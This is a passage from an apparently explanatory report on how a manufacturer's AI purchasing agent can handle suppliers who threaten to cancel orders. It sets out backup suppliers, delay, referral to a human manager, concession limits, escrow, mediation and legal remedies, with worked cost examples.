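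The proof assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly, which a manufacturer and its suppliers usually can't do. DiGiovanni's agenda also identifies a flaw in the more flexible version. That version offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same type of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't confirmed it formally.

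### Having less to lose

Ordinary precautions don't require the counterpart to understand or trust anything unusual. The evidence for them comes mostly from theory and from dealings between people, and their value to AI agents facing threats is largely untested.

Reducing the harm from a cancellation helps against both pretenders and committed types. In the single-threat game, the manufacturer's average loss per supplier is the share of committed suppliers multiplied by the harm, or 2 per cent of $100,000. If a standby contract with a second supplier reduces the harm to $30,000, the average loss falls from $2,000 to $600, so the contract is worth up to $1,400 per order. The break-even probability also rises to a third. The 20 committed suppliers in every 1,000 still make threats, but pretenders can make only 40, instead of 180, before the agent does better by refusing all threats.

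The Dutch ransomware cases and the experiments on anger support part of this, since people with adequate backups or a good alternative had less reason to give in. The agent should still check who owns the second supplier, because if the same person controls both suppliers, the alternative will disappear when the agent needs it.

Splitting the order into four deliveries also reduces the loss from a single cancellation. If each delivery has $25,000 at stake, a demand for $10,000 is worth paying only when the threat is more than 40 per cent likely to be real. But the supplier now has four chances to make a threat, and it may ask for less each time.

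### Delay and referral to a person

Waiting helps most against anger. Suppose a threat is 16 per cent likely to be real, and three quarters of that risk comes from anger that will pass by Monday. Refusing today would cost $16,000 on average, and paying would cost $10,000. If the supplier will wait and the delay costs $1,500, refusing on Monday would cost $5,500 on average, including the delay. Waiting does not release a supplier from a binding contract. A supplier that is pretending can keep pretending over a weekend, but the agent can use the time to call the supplier's other customers.

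Referring the decision to a person gives the manufacturer a chance to notice what its agent has missed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software around an AI agent can require approval before certain actions. It also warns that the demands on human overseers can outgrow their ability to intervene. A manager who can investigate 20 threats a day cannot keep up if 300 arrive in an hour, and someone feigning irrationality could use many accounts to send that many on purpose.

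A pretender can also set a deadline that expires before the manager can respond, such as midnight on Sunday when the manager is away until Monday. If the agent pays when nobody answers, all 980 pretenders in the example have a reason to send their threats at the weekend, and they could take up to $9.8 million. If it refuses, pretenders gain nothing from the timing, but committed suppliers with real weekend deadlines will still cancel. Two such cancellations would cost the manufacturer $200,000. A manager on call could prevent some of that loss.

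A human manager may also be swayed by anger, since student sellers in the experiments conceded more when they read angry remarks. The agent could therefore send the manager the demand, the supplier's record and the likely harm, but leave out the insults. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads to better decisions about threats.

### Limits and conditional payments

Pretenders who know the limit on each concession know how much to ask for, so an annual limit is also useful. An agent that may concede up to $2,000 per order and $20,000 a year can't lose more than $20,000 a year to pretenders, however many orders it handles. But pretenders could still use up the allowance by March, leaving the agent with nothing to concede if a committed supplier makes a threat in April.

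If the agent does pay, it can put the money in escrow, where an independent company holds it until the parts arrive. This doesn't deter a supplier that is only feigning irrationality, because that supplier always meant to ship and will collect the money. Escrow is more useful against a supplier that may do harm even after the agent pays.

Refusing the owner who cancels on a whim costs the manufacturer $30,000 on average, and paying him directly costs $35,000, because he still cancels a quarter of the time. With escrow, the manufacturer gets its $10,000 back if he cancels, which lowers the cost of paying to $32,500, still more than refusing. But if the prospect of losing the money cut the chance of cancellation to 15 per cent, paying through escrow would cost $23,500. The agent should choose the escrow company itself, since a dishonest supplier could propose one that it controls.

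### A way to back down

A pretender whose bluff is called may carry out its threat to avoid looking weak. When 5 per cent of pretenders did so in the earlier example, the manufacturer's average loss rose from $2,000 to $3,800 per supplier. The agent could prevent some of these cancellations by offering the supplier a way to save face, such as paying the invoice two weeks early so that the sales director can tell his boss he won better terms. A committed supplier whose real concern is its pride may also accept, but one that is bound by a forfeit can't.

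Making it easy to back down also encourages bluffing. Suppose the agent is known to give in to a quarter of threats at random, and a successful bluff gains the pretender $10,000. If a failed bluff costs $5,000 in goodwill, bluffing loses $1,250 on average. If a graceful exit cuts that cost to $1,000, bluffing gains $1,750 on average, so every pretender has a reason to try it. The agent should therefore offer a graceful exit only when a dispute is close to breaking down.

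A mediator can make the offer without either side seeming to give in. A supplier that is only pretending can privately tell the mediator that it would ship, and a committed one can explain what is stopping it. Formal models suggest that mediators can shorten a standoff, depending on how much the mediators reveal. A supplier could also agree to mediation just to find out how badly a cancellation would hurt the manufacturer.

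### What the law can do

Extortion laws mostly cover threats of violence, damage or exposure, and a threat to break a contract usually leads only to a civil claim. If the manufacturer has an even chance of recovering $60,000 through that claim after a cancellation, its expected loss falls to $70,000. The risk of paying damages may also deter a pretender from cancelling to look tough, but it won't stop an owner who ignores costs.

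Sales law in most American states offers a more direct test. A buyer with good reason to doubt that a seller will deliver can demand written assurance. If the seller doesn't provide it within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the buyer can treat the contract as broken and buy elsewhere. A supplier that is only pretending must then drop the act or risk losing the order. A committed supplier will probably refuse, which at least warns the manufacturer earlier. The test is of little use when the parts are due the next day.

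A manufacturer that wants to recover money it paid under economic duress has to act quickly. In the English case *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), a shipyard demanded 10 per cent more for a tanker it had already agreed to build. The buyers paid because they had a valuable charter waiting for the ship. The judge accepted that this was duress, but the buyers lost because they waited about eight months after delivery to make their claim. An agent that pays should therefore object in writing, keep the supplier's messages and alert a lawyer at once. It should leave any talk of prosecution to the lawyer, since threatening someone with criminal charges to get money is itself a crime in some places.
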